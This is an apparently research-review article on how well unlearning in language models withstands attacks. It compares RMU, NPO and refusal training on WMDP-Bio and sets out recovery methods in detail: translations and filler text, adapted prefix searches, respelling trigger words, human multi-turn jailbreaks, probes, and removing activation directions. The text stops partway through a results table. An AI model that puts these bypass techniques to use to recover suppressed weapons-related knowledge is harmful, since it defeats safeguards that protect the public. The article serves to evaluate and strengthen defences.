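# How well unlearning in language models withstands prompting, fine-tuning and weight-level attacks

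## Unlearning, attacker access and the measure of recovery

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge while keeping its other abilities. The idea comes from privacy. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company delete their data, but a model already trained on the data keeps traces of it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats such a retrained model as the ideal that methods needing less computation should approach. Language models learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so nobody retrains one for each request. Researchers instead look for a short round of extra training that has nearly the same effect.

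Developers have since taken up unlearning for safety. A model trained on internet text picks up knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and a developer may want to remove that knowledge before anyone uses the model. This is harder than deleting a customer's records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a 2026 paper on definitions, reserves the word "untraining" for undoing the influence of particular training examples. Unlearning in the stricter sense generalises from the examples to everything of their kind, until the model predicts them no better than one never trained on the subject. Removing hazardous knowledge requires this stricter kind of unlearning, because no developer can list every passage that contains it. The developer works from two samples, a forget set of texts whose knowledge should be removed and a retain set of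 texts on which the model should behave as before.

### Why developers do not rely on refusals

Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. Developers could also filter dangerous documents out of the training data, but an attacker can restore the information by fine-tuning the model, that is, by training it a little further. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed unlearning to counter jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it lacks.

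Unlearning knowledge of biology and computer security takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a company offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The company would have to check these users' identity and purpose.

### Suppressed and removed knowledge

The argument for unlearning over refusal holds only if the knowledge has left the model. Deeb and Roger (2024) ask in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* whether unlearning removes information from the weights (the numbers set during training) or only makes it harder to reach. Knowledge is suppressed if it is still in the weights but the model does not show it, and removed if nobody can recover it from the weights.

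Refusals are clearly suppression, as are methods that act while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged, such as corrupting the input or filtering the output. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that these inference-time methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying representation intact. Methods that change the weights are disputed because they can either suppress knowledge or remove it.

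Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, offer a workable test, under which unlearning has failed if an attacker can regain significant accuracy either without updating the weights or by updating them with data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge. An attack that supplies no biology, for example, can only recover biology the model already contained. A successful attack therefore proves that the knowledge was suppressed, but if an attack fails, the knowledge may be gone or the attack may have been too weak.

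Removal can also be partial. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tests blends of an original model's weights with those of its unlearned version in varying proportions. As the unlearned version's share increases, the blend behaves like the original for much of the range. Then word-for-word reproduction of the forget set declines, followed later by knowledge of its content, a sequence the paper summarizes as "first suppress, then unlearn". Both measurements are based on the model's outputs, so they do not establish that the later stage would survive an attack. However, they make it reasonable to expect that some methods remove part of the knowledge and hide the rest.

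### How RMU works

Li and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that most of the later attacks target. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model to scramble the activations on hazardous text and leave them unchanged on other text.

The developer first picks a fairly early layer, ℓ, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Li and colleagues chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model from 2023 with seven billion weights, and layer 15 for the larger Yi-34B.

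Next the developer draws a random vector **u** with one entry for each activation in the layer. The developer picks each entry from the interval between 0 and 1, scales the vector to length 1 and keeps it fixed throughout training. A number *c* sets how far the activations should move along **u**. Its value is 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B.

The forget loss is the average squared distance between the activations of the model in training and the target *c***u**, taken over all tokens *t* of a hazardous text:

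$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here *M*(*t*) stands for the activations of token *t* at layer ℓ, and *L* for the number of tokens in the text *x*. Training reduces this quantity, which reaches zero when every token of every hazardous text has the same activations, regardless of the token's meaning.

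A retain loss of the same form holds the model in place on ordinary text. It measures the squared distance from the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The full objective is the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

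with α set to 1,200 on Zephyr-7B. Training lasts a few hundred steps and changes only layer ℓ and the two layers below it. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, the developer alternates between the two, one update at a time.

This stops a model from answering partly because it increases the length of the activations, which makes them hard for later layers to process. Li and colleagues found this when they studied an earlier version of the method, which steered activations towards those of a "novice". The direction hardly mattered, and a random one worked equally well. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that steering activations towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. Łucki and colleagues observed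 that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the activations of every token after it, and the model typically produces gibberish.

Neither loss refers to particular facts, and the layers above ℓ keep their original weights. That alone is reason to suspect that RMU suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. As evidence against this, Li and colleagues reported that simple classifiers trained on the activations of RMU models did little better than guessing the answers. But they conceded that, with only three layers changed, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

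RMU also removes harmless knowledge close to its target. Li and colleagues had assembled a retain set of general biology papers but used Wikipedia text instead, because RMU worked better when the retain set did not resemble the forget set and the model could not relearn the unlearned material from it. Without biology papers in the retain set, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, while its accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

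### Three methods for comparison

Three other methods recur in the experiments, two of them for unlearning and one for refusal.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, lowers the probability that the model gives to each forget-set answer, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. The training updates get smaller as that probability falls. Łucki and colleagues added a retain loss because plain NPO ruined the model's general ability in their first trials.

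Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better at the same time. *SIMU* (2025) writes the objective as the retain-set loss minus the forget-set loss, and the forget-set loss can grow without limit. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama-3-8B in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The model's performance on hazardous knowledge fell to chance, but it could barely write fluent text.

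Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard form of safety training that takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable. Łucki and colleagues built their refusal baseline from hazardous biology questions, using one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred answer to each question and the correct answer as the rejected one.

The refusal baseline tests the claim that unlearning removes knowledge that refusal training only hides. If the claim is true, attacks that undo DPO should fail against RMU and NPO.

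### WMDP-Bio and MMLU

Testing a model directly for weapons knowledge would require a public list of dangerous questions. Li and colleagues avoided this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is a component of it. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four choices each, so guessing scores 25%. Its topics include virology, the history of biological weapons and methods for reconstructing viruses in the laboratory.

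The WMDP Benchmark compares its public biology questions with 122 others that were set aside during writing as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on this private set as on WMDP-Bio, both before and after RMU, which supports using the public questions as a stand-in. The paper also cautions that, although a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into the steps of a working plan.

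General ability must be tested separately, because otherwise a developer could appear to have made a model unlearn something by damaging the whole model. The usual test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

On both tests, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as its answer. A model therefore receives a score even if it would refuse or write gibberish in conversation. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of dangerous ability, but it lets readers compare all the attacks on the same scale.

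For Zephyr-7B, Łucki and colleagues measured the following accuracies before any attack:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| NPO with retain loss | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO refusal baseline | 27.9% | 49.7% |

RMU lowers the WMDP-Bio score by 34.5 points and the MMLU score by only one, which is why it became the method that others try to outperform. Li and colleagues had obtained nearly the same result with the same model, a fall from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP-Bio. The model in the bottom row, which has only learned to refuse, has the lowest WMDP-Bio score of the four, even though the scoring ignores refusals as such. A score near chance is therefore no evidence that knowledge has been removed, and only an attack can distinguish removal from learned refusal.

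Zephyr-7B is small and old by current standards, but it is still a common test bed. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares a new unlearning method with RMU on this model, using WMDP and MMLU.

### Three levels of attacker access

Which attacks count depends on what the attacker can do with the model.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the output, sometimes with token probabilities. Ordinary customers of a closed model have this level of access.

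Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples. The provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy without ever seeing its weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for a provider that unlearns after the customer's fine-tuning and just before serving the model, so the customer's training cannot undo the protection. This requires the provider to repeat the unlearning for every customised copy. If the provider instead unlearns once and then lets customers fine-tune the result, their training can remove the protection.

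The highest level is full access to the weights, which an attacker can get if the developer publishes them or someone steals them. The attacker can then fine-tune the model without oversight, delete chosen weights or alter activations while the model runs. Li and colleagues did not design RMU to withstand this, and they reported that fine-tuning restored an unlearned model's cybersecurity knowledge. Once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot repeat the unlearning on copies that others have downloaded.

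Che and colleagues also divide the attacks, but by method. Input-space attacks change only the prompt, while tampering attacks change the model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning through a provider's service counts as tampering, even though the provider carries it out. This division does not exactly match the division by access, because finding an attack can take more access than using it. For example, some adversarial prompts are found by a search that uses the model's weights to compute which changes of wording help. An attacker can run that search on a copy of the model and then use the resulting prompt in an ordinary chat window, if the served model is similar enough to the copy.

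Łucki and colleagues assume that the attacker has the highest level of access throughout, and either has the original model or can reconstruct an equivalent. They acknowledge that these assumptions go beyond what RMU was built for, but they test RMU this way because full access shows whether knowledge remains in the weights, regardless of who can later reach it. An attack that needs the weights can therefore prove that knowledge in a closed model was suppressed rather than removed, but it doesn't threaten that model while the weights stay secret.

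### The recovery fraction

Accuracy after an attack means little without the accuracies before it. A result of 50% on WMDP-Bio would be a large recovery for a model that unlearning had brought down to 30%, and a small one for a model that had only ever dropped to 48%. The recovery fraction puts attacks on one scale by asking what share of the lost accuracy came back:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

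The three terms are the accuracies of the attacked, unlearned and original models on the same test. A value of 0 means the attack recovered none of the accuracy lost in unlearning, and a value of 1 means it recovered all of it.

Łucki and colleagues supply a case to work through. They fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on five examples from the forget set, and in the best run its accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9% to 62.4%. The original model had scored 64.4%, so

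$$R = \frac{62.4 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = \frac{32.5}{34.5} \approx 0.94$$

The attack restored 94% of what RMU had taken away. MMLU was 58.0% afterwards, so the model was about as capable as the original. Five texts can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, which suggests that the model recalled knowledge already in its weights. But because the examples came from the unlearned domain, a stricter experiment is needed to rule out relearning.

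The recovery fraction is not precise to two decimals. With 1,273 questions, sampling error from the choice of questions alone gives an accuracy near 62% a 95% margin of error of about ±2.7 points, or about ±0.08 on the recovery fraction in this example. Gaps of a few hundredths are too small to rank attacks by. The fraction is also unstable when unlearning had little effect, because the denominator is then small.

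Published results often use other ratios. Deeb and Roger report their main finding, 88%, as a share of the pre-unlearning accuracy. That share is well above zero even before an attack. For the RMU model it is 46% (29.9% divided by the original 64.4%), and pure guessing would give 39%. Che and colleagues use an "unlearning score" that describes the model before the attack. It is the fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the fall in general ability, divided by the distance between the original accuracy and chance, and a perfect method scores 1. On Llama-3-8B, RMU scored 0.84 and gradient difference only 0.17, because it had damaged the model so badly. A method that only suppresses knowledge, with little damage to general ability, will have both a high unlearning score and a high recovery fraction.

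A recovery fraction is specific to one attack and its budget of examples, computing power and attempts. The highest fraction anyone has recovered from a model is a lower bound on how much suppressed knowledge it holds, and a better attack can raise that bound.

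## Attacks through the prompt

Attacks through the prompt need the least access to the model. They do not change its weights, so a prompt that contains no answers can only recover knowledge the model has kept.

### The Harry Potter model

In an early attempt at unlearning, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, unlearn the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned it on text in which generic words replaced the names and terms peculiar to the books. They then gave the model unfinished passages about Harry Potter and had GPT-4 grade how much familiarity with the series each continuation showed. They also checked the probabilities of single words. For example, the model no longer gave "magic" a high probability after "Harry Potter studies". They did not think such tests were conclusive. They compared verifying unlearning to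 jailbreaking, and released the model for others to probe.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the unlearned model's Familiarity score was 77% below the original's. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not close the gap. Two jailbreak prompts raised the score modestly, as did putting the opening lines of the first book, or a summary without the answers, before the passage.

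Trivia questions made a bigger difference. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 of them about the books. The gap between the original and unlearned models shrank greatly when they had to choose between two answers, and the unlearned model did better than the original when they had to write short answers. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the training had taught the model to avoid the books' vocabulary. Using that vocabulary raises the Familiarity score, but a model can answer A or B without it. This explanation fits the two-choice result better than the short-answer result, because short answers often require names from the books. The more likely reason for the short-answer result is that the training had covered continuing a story but not answering questions.

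Trivia questions barely count as an attack, since any reader of the books might ask them. The 77% drop therefore reflected how the model continued stories more than what it knew. Tests of hazardous knowledge can mislead in the same way, because their results also depend on how the evaluator asks the question and what counts as an answer.

### Rephrasing, translation and solved examples

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested simple changes of wording on two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, both applied to Zephyr-7B and to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer chat model from Meta. LLMU raises the model's error on the forget set and penalises changes in its predictions on the retain set.

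One of their techniques, five-shot prompting, puts five solved multiple-choice questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or physics, before the real question to encourage the model to answer in the same way. They also rewrote the questions as conversations or poems, replaced technical terms with everyday words, added irrelevant text and translated the questions into eleven languages.

On the cybersecurity questions of WMDP, translation into Farsi raised the accuracy of the LLMU version of Llama from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. This was the largest reported gain, at 1,750%.

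Doshi and Stickland graded what the model wrote and counted refusals and gibberish as wrong, so a model can score below chance here. Any prompt that gets the model to write a letter then raises its score, even if the letter is a guess. On WMDP-Bio, the best rewording for the RMU version of Zephyr was a translation into Hindi, which doubled its accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%. However, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39.1% to 32.1%. Dividing overall accuracy by accuracy on answered questions shows that the model answered 37% of the questions before the translation and 91% after it.

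Łucki and colleagues attacked the same published RMU model. When they took its most probable letter as its answer, it scored 29.9% without any attack. The translation therefore recovered nothing beyond what this scoring method had already counted.

A fairer comparison treats each unanswered question as a random guess, with a 25% chance of being correct. The last column of the table applies this correction to the best rewording for each model on WMDP-Bio.

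| Model and method | Accuracy as written | Share of questions answered | Recovery fraction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 0.03 |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | −0.19 |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 0.05 |
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 0.37 |

The attack recovered a substantial amount of knowledge only from the LLMU version of Llama. That model had been answering one question in twenty. A Hindi translation got it to answer most of them, and it was right 49% of the time. For LLMU on Zephyr, the apparent gain becomes a loss. All four results are also the best of about 40 rewordings, chosen by their scores on the test itself, which makes the attack look more effective than it is.

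These prompts failed on RMU, but the knowledge may still have been in the models. When Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models on ordinary web text, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

### Filler text and ELM

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried similar rewordings on eight unlearning methods and three model families. They scored each model by both its written output and its most probable answer letter, which shows whether a model that doesn't give the answer can still identify it.

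The published RMU version of Zephyr responded with only a letter 37% of the time, and 39% of those responses were correct. When it wrote something else, its most probable letter was right 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing. This supports the correction used in the table, at least for RMU. The model's accuracy by most probable letter was 30% with the original wording and between 27% and 33% across about twenty rewordings. A Hindi translation raised its written accuracy only to 17.6%, compared with the 29.3% that Doshi and Stickland found with the same model, so the effect evidently depends on the details of the translation or the prompt as well as on the language.

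By contrast, the version of Zephyr unlearned with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), another method that changes the weights, nearly always answered with a letter. It was right only about 30% of the time, so the knowledge appeared to be gone. But when Jang and colleagues put meaningless Hindi placeholder text before the English question, accuracy rose to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, so the recovery fraction was about 0.75. English or Latin filler raised accuracy to about 39%, while translating the question into Hindi had no effect.

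The filler contained no biology, so the ELM model must have kept the knowledge in its weights. The result also held for ELM versions of Mistral-7B and two Llama-3 models, whose accuracy, measured by the most probable letter, rose from 29–34% to 47–59%. Jang and colleagues do not know why the Hindi text works, but suggest that unusual sequences of tokens may disrupt the learned suppression.

The paper describes RMU's removal of knowledge as robust, but its results support only the claim that a fixed list of rewordings does not undo it. Models treated with four other methods also resisted the prompts, but they lost general ability and may simply be worse at answering any question.

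### Why standard prompt search fails on RMU

Instead of using a fixed list of prompts, an attacker can have a computer search for one. The best-known search method is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It adds a string of arbitrary tokens after the question, then changes the string to make the answer more likely to begin with a chosen opening, usually a phrase of agreement. At each step, it uses gradients computed from the weights to estimate which changes would help, tries a batch of them and keeps the best one. This often works on models trained to refuse, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue.

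Both the WMDP paper and Dang and colleagues had reported that GCG did not work on RMU. Łucki and colleagues attribute this to the noise that RMU adds to the activations. In one WMDP question, the noise began at the first token of the word "virulence", and the activations of all tokens from there on pointed in nearly the same direction. A string placed after the question comes too late to prevent this, and the noise also corrupts the signal that guides GCG's search.

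GCG also has the wrong objective for attacking RMU, since it searches for a prompt that makes the model open with a phrase of agreement. When Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU model the beginning of a correct answer, it still continued with gibberish, so getting it to agree first would not help. They warn that standard GCG can make an unlearning method based on noise look safer than it is.

Łucki and colleagues' adapted search places the string before the question, so that the model does not treat the topic as hazardous. It also favours strings that bring the unlearned model's internal activations closer to those of the original model, which provides a measure of progress before the answers improve. They ran the search on six WMDP questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not, and put the resulting prefix before every question in the test.

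Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose to 53.9% for RMU (recovery fraction 0.70), 46.0% for NPO (0.47) and 49.0% for the DPO refusal baseline (0.58). All three models had therefore kept much of the knowledge. NPO withstood the search modestly better than the refusal baseline, but RMU did worse.

Łucki and colleagues also bypassed RMU by altering the spelling of words. RMU changes only early layers, which respond largely to the surface form of words. Inserting stray characters at regular intervals made no significant difference to the RMU model's accuracy. They then used the model's activations to find the words that set off the noise, and broke up only those words. This brought the RMU model's accuracy within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions.

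Neither result shows that an attacker could hold a useful conversation with the model, because the test measures only the probabilities of four answer letters, and a conversation depends on the generated text. Łucki and colleagues found it fairly easy to make the RMU model write fluently again, but many of its fluent answers were wrong. Across 24 prefixes, the most accurate ones did not always produce the most natural text. An attacker who lacks the expertise to check the answers may believe the wrong ones, and an evaluator who counts every fluent, compliant reply as a successful jailbreak will make a similar mistake.

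### Finding a prompt and using it

Finding these prompts requires far more access to the model than using them does. The prefix search compares the weights of the unlearned model with those of the original, and the respelling attack uses the unlearned model's activations. If the weights are secret, an attacker would have to run either search on a similar model and hope that the resulting prompts also work on the target.

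There is little evidence on such transfer. Łucki and colleagues gave the respelled questions they had made for the RMU version of Zephyr to an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model. Its accuracy improved by up to 29%. The same questions also extracted more knowledge from the NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr. But Zephyr is built on a model from Mistral, which also made Mixtral, so the two are more alike than two models picked at random. The experiment also provides little evidence about the prefixes, which might transfer better or worse than altered spelling.

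A prefix can fail even on the model for which it was found if the prompt format changes. Chat services wrap each message in a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. Łucki and colleagues found some prefixes that worked only with the template and others that worked only without it. In one case accuracy was 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without. An attacker who searches for a prefix on a copy of the model must therefore also match the service's format. The best prefix found for RMU reached 51.4% in tests with the template, and the best in tests without it reached 53.9%.

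### Searching without the weights

Attackers can also search for prompts by trial and error, using only a model's replies or token probabilities. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had one language model write prompts for an unlearned model and rewrite the most successful ones over several rounds. On 100 WMDP-Bio questions, the search succeeded on 93% against a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to answer "I don't know", 60% against NPO and 31% against gradient difference. Asking the questions directly had succeeded on between 21% and 32%. The test did not include RMU.

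These rates overstate what an attacker could learn. The model that writes the prompts is given the correct answer and may try up to 4,220 prompts for each question. It may therefore find a prompt that makes the target model choose the right letter even if the target lacks the relevant knowledge, and someone who already has the answer does not need the attack. The low figure for gradient difference shows that this search does not always succeed, although heavy damage to that model would have the same effect. The results are useful to a developer who knows the answers and wants to find leaks, but they are not comparable with recovery fractions.

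The evidence on how RMU withstands this kind of search comes from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the authors' biographies and then make it unlearn some of them. Rybak and colleagues raised the share of leaked answers from 0.25% to 16.5% on a small RMU model. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used a similar search on a larger RMU model and reported 84.3%, close to the 87.5% for a model without any unlearning.

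Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies defined a leak. Rybak and colleagues required a nearly complete answer, while Gupta and colleagues counted any reply that an automated judge scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who checked ten of those replies agreed with the judge on seven, and two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. The test also covered only 40 questions about two authors. Simple translation again achieved little, with leaks in 2.95% of cases on a separate measure based on shared wording. TOFU is also an imperfect guide to hazardous knowledge, because its models learn the facts in a brief round of fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

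### Human jailbreaks of RMU

The most realistic test of RMU used experienced human red teamers, who try to make models misbehave so that developers can fix the faults. Nathaniel Li, the first author of the WMDP paper, and colleagues at the company Scale AI hired them for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The red teamers could send an RMU model as many chat messages as they liked, but had no access to its weights or token probabilities. They worked on 43 WMDP-Bio questions that the researchers had rewritten to require a written answer, and the experiment ended after a total of 240 hours of work.

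The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including standard GCG. The red teamers' success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best automated attack, and 25.6 points higher than that of all six combined, counting a question as solved if any of them solved it. On 43 questions, these leads amount to about 17 and 11 questions. Of the red teamers' successful jailbreaks, 85.7% took more than one message, whereas the automated attacks were limited to one.

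The red teamers' lead over the automated attacks might have been smaller against an adapted search, because those attacks ran with default settings and the noise from RMU defeats standard GCG. The exact margin is also uncertain because there were so few questions. But the red teamers recovered knowledge in written answers, which people graded by hand, using the access an ordinary customer has. The rewordings that failed in Jang and colleagues' experiments were fixed in advance, whereas a person can read each reply and adjust the next prompt.

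RMU still made the attacks harder. The red teamers had at most 30 minutes for each attempt on models trained to refuse harmful requests. They found that too short for the biology questions, so the researchers lifted the limit. Even without it, they succeeded less often against RMU than against any of the refusal-based defences, although the two tests used different questions and grading. Li, Han and colleagues suspect that the red teamers' lack of technical training in biosecurity limited their success, and that attackers who know the field would recover more of the unlearned knowledge.

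## Removing directions, pruning and rounding weights

Instead of searching for the right prompt, an attacker who has a model's weights can read the activations at every layer, change them while the model runs, delete selected weights or round all the weights to lower precision. None of these methods trains the model, so any accuracy the attacker regains comes from knowledge that unlearning left behind.

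### Reading the intermediate layers

The simplest approach is to inspect the model without changing it. A language model computes its answer over many layers, and a final matrix turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. If unlearning only blocked an answer near the last layer, the logit lens should reveal that answer in earlier layers.

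Łucki and colleagues tested this on WMDP-Bio by taking the most probable of the four answer letters at each layer. In the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers became readable at layer 19 of 32. At its best layer, the RMU model scored 31.8%, the NPO model 38.6% and the DPO refusal baseline 48.2%, giving recovery fractions of 0.06, 0.26 and 0.56. (The paper's text gives 56% accuracy for the refusal baseline, but its table gives 48.2%.) RMU's gain of 1.9 points probably comes from picking the best of 32 layers, which raises any model's score, since the original model gained 1.8 points in the same way.

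The RMU model answers as well as the original once an attacker removes a few directions from its activations. The logit lens missed nearly all of this knowledge, which seemed to be gone from every layer. That result agrees with the classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained on RMU activations. The refusal baseline looks different, behaving as expected of a model that knows the answer and has learned not to give it.

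One reason is that the logit lens reads activations from the middle of the model as if they used the same coordinates as those at the end. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) points out that unlearning can change the geometry of the activations without removing the underlying association. RMU changes the geometry by design, since it adds a long vector to the activations from an early layer onwards. The paper instead uses a "Jacobian lens", which passes the activations through a linear approximation of the remaining layers before reading them out.

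Activations can also contain information that the final matrix does not use. For example, if activations had just two numbers and the final matrix used only the first, a model could store the answer to every question in the second, and neither its output nor the logit lens would show those answers.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into a theorem. Let *W* be the final matrix and **v** a direction in the space of activations. Moving an activation along **v** adds a multiple of *W***v** to the token scores. If *W***v** has the same value for every token, all scores rise equally and the probabilities stay the same. The paper uses ε for the largest deviation of *W***v** from such a constant. Let *S* be the sensitive fact, μ<sub>S</sub> the average position along **v** for a given fact, and τ² the variance of random noise along **v**. Under some assumptions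 about the noise, the information about *S* in the output *Z*, given the prompt and the text so far, *C*, and in the activations *R* satisfies

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R)\ge \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

where *N* measures how widely the positions spread out. The first bound shrinks to zero with ε, and the second does not contain ε at all. A model can therefore give away nothing in its output while its activations hold as much as before. The theorem proves that this can happen, but whether it has happened in a particular model is a matter for experiment.

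Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such hidden knowledge with a stronger probe. Earlier classifiers only chose among four letters. The new probe starts as a copy of the model's final matrix, and the researchers retrained it at each layer to write out answers in words. They trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the remaining 20%. For WMDP-Bio, they dropped the answer choices and had a language model grade the written answers. The probe recovered more knowledge from RMU than from NPO or SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, even though RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy (31.2%, against 42.5% and 41.6%).

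This is good evidence that linear classifiers had made RMU look better than it is. It is less clear how much knowledge the activations held, because here the researchers trained a probe the size of Zephyr's final matrix, which has about 130 million entries. A probe that large can learn from the training questions what a typical answer looks like, or pick up facts that help with the test questions. Running the same probe on a model that had never seen the material would show the size of this effect.

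A probe result is useful when it does reveal remaining knowledge. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) lists several studies that found supposedly forgotten knowledge with the logit lens, trained probes and similar tools. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that models with more residual knowledge in their activations were easier to attack, across several model sizes and unlearning methods.

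Failing to find the knowledge is much weaker evidence than finding it, but some researchers still treat it as proof of erasure. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the logit lens recovers only 1.5% of the forget set in English and 1.2% in Hindi after unlearning at the right layers, and takes this as confirmation that the knowledge is gone. RMU had also passed this test, even though the model still retained knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned.

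### How orthogonalization works

The activations for one token at one layer of Zephyr-7B are a list of 4,096 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. RMU pushes this arrow in a fixed direction when the text is hazardous. Orthogonalization estimates that direction and removes it, in three steps:

1. Run the original and the unlearned model on the same forget-set text, and average each model's activations at every layer.
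2. At each layer, subtract the original model's average from the unlearned model's. The result is the difference **d**.
3. While the unlearned model answers questions, subtract from every activation **a** its component along **d**:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the original model's average is (1, 2) and the unlearned model's is (4, 6). Then **d** = (3, 4), which has length 5. If a token's activation in the unlearned model is (5, 5), its dot product with **d** is 15 + 20 = 35, and dividing by the squared length, 25, gives 1.4. The component along **d** is 1.4 × (3, 4) = (4.2, 5.6), and subtracting it from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6).

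If unlearning shifted this token's activation by exactly **d**, the original activation was (2, 1). The attack does not restore it, but removing the component along **d** from (2, 1) also gives (0.8, −0.6), so the attacked activation keeps everything in the original except its position along **d**. That loss is half of the information in two dimensions but is usually negligible in 4,096, where the later layers can work almost as they did before unlearning.

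The attack removes one direction per layer, averaged over many texts, and adds no facts to the model. An attacker can make the change permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can produce output along the removed direction.

### Results on Zephyr-7B

The first attack of this kind on RMU, in 2024, removed a single direction at all layers. It raised the RMU-trained Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 54.2%, a recovery fraction of 0.70. The researchers concluded that most of RMU's effect came from noise, and that a deeper change prevented the attack from recovering the rest of the knowledge.

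Łucki and colleagues then computed a separate direction for each layer, and the rest came back too:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | Recovery fraction | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 1.01 | 57.1% → 57.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 0.45 | 52.1% → 45.6% |
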